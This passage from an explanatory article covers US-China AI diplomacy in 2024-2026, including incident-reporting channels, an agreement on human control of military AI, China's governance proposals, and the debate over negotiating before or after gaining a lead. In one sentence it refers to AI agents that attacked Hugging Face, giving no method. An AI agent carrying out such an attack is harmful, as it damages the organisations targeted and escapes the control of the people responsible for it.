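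From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They developed equipment to measure the material in a sealed container and show inspectors only whether it passed, without revealing the design of a warhead. The governments never put the system into regular use. An AI version might run an agreed set of safety tests on a sealed computer and release only the results. Agreeing on the tests would be harder because, while the properties of plutonium are known, nobody yet knows which test results would prove that a very capable AI system is safe.

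More limited cooperation avoids most of these problems. Two countries can compare testing methods, warn each other about accidents or work on preventing AI-assisted terrorism without showing each other their best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several such projects and note that each can go ahead even if the others fail. None of them would stop either country from racing, but they can make a race less dangerous.

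### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first agreement between the United States and China on AI was narrow. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or require either military to give up anything it was known to want.

Talks resumed in the autumn of 2026. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces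 both announcements. They match almost word for word, but the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Even then, a warning could come late. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have told Beijing who was behind the attack until OpenAI worked that out.

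Officials also have to answer each other's calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have improved since then. The two armed forces held talks on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3 and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings give officials practice in explaining accidents to each other, though they don't concern AI.

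UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, reported that the United States and China had confirmed their next AI exchange for November 27. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing methods are a promising subject because sharing them need not expose the models themselves. No agreement from the meeting is publicly known as of early December.

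The clearest result of the month was the agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said it meant that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. That is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the word "major" could exclude many operations, and approving a machine's recommendation in two seconds would technically count as involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

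On November 20, a day after rejecting "globalist regulation" of AI, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would cover or when, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The statement doesn't restrict anything yet, but it is a change in what he says, because joint limits with China are the kind of restriction he had dismissed.

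### What China says it wants

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing prefers to write the wider rules through the United Nations. When asked in September whether a dialogue with the United States was enough, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

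China published its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It called for human control and for testing AI systems according to their risk, and it opposed using technology to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. These proposals consist mainly of principles and offers to share technology with poorer countries, and they do not provide for foreign inspections of Chinese laboratories. Beijing can support them without giving up much and gain goodwill from governments that resent American chip controls.

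China has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since 1997, but it has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In July 2024 it also suspended separate arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing might make the same arguments about AI, where it is also behind.

The AI dialogue also depends on other bargains. China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two countries extended their tariff truce by only two months beyond November 10, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Linking the subjects gives each government more to bargain with, but a trade dispute could also end the talks about losing control of AI.

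### Whether to win first and negotiate afterward

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large lead. It considers a lead essential for democracies to get favorable terms. On this view, if China is close behind, it has little reason to accept limits because it may soon be in front. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, similarly said of the September summit that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

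Critics reply that trying to get far ahead would destroy the trust an agreement needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its rival that it must race too, and makes the rival doubt that mutual restraint was ever possible. In 2025, they did not think the United States and China were in a full race yet, partly because researchers still moved between the two countries and many leading models were open. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies now keep more of their best models to themselves, which weakens that evidence.

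The critics' argument becomes stronger as the lead the United States seeks grows. No American promise about its later conduct could reassure China, because nobody could punish the United States for breaking its word once it had a decisive advantage. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese officials can compare that assurance with the future Anthropic prefers, in which Chinese AI has few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

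History does not clearly show whether it is better to seek an agreement before or after gaining a lead. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had secured control of the technology everywhere else. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. This suggests that a big lead may make the country behind determined to catch up before it signs an agreement.

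In 1921, the United States was on course to build the world's most powerful navy, and that lead helped it negotiate naval limits. It invited its rivals to Washington and offered to scrap many of its own ships, including some still under construction. Britain and Japan agreed to limits within three months. The lead helped because the government was willing to give it up. Anthropic wants the United States to keep its lead in AI while negotiating, which gives China less reason to agree.

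In 1979, NATO announced that it would place new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on that type of weapon. When the missiles began to arrive in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that banned such missiles. Supporters of pressure credit the missiles for the treaty, while others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons.

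Time is a serious problem for the plan to win the AI race first and negotiate afterward. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, and they relied on satellites that both countries already had. If talks on AI limits began in January 2028 and took as long, there would be no agreement until the middle of 2030. The United States and China could develop and test ways of monitoring chips before then, without committing to any limit. The United States would give up little of its lead by doing so, and an agreement would need monitoring whether the two countries negotiated before or after the race was won.

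The events of November suggest that the United States can negotiate with China while putting pressure on it, at least at the present level of pressure. Xi made the agreement on military AI only three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict rented chips. But Beijing gave up almost nothing in that agreement. A limit on training would require it to give up the chance of catching up while American controls continued to hold it back.
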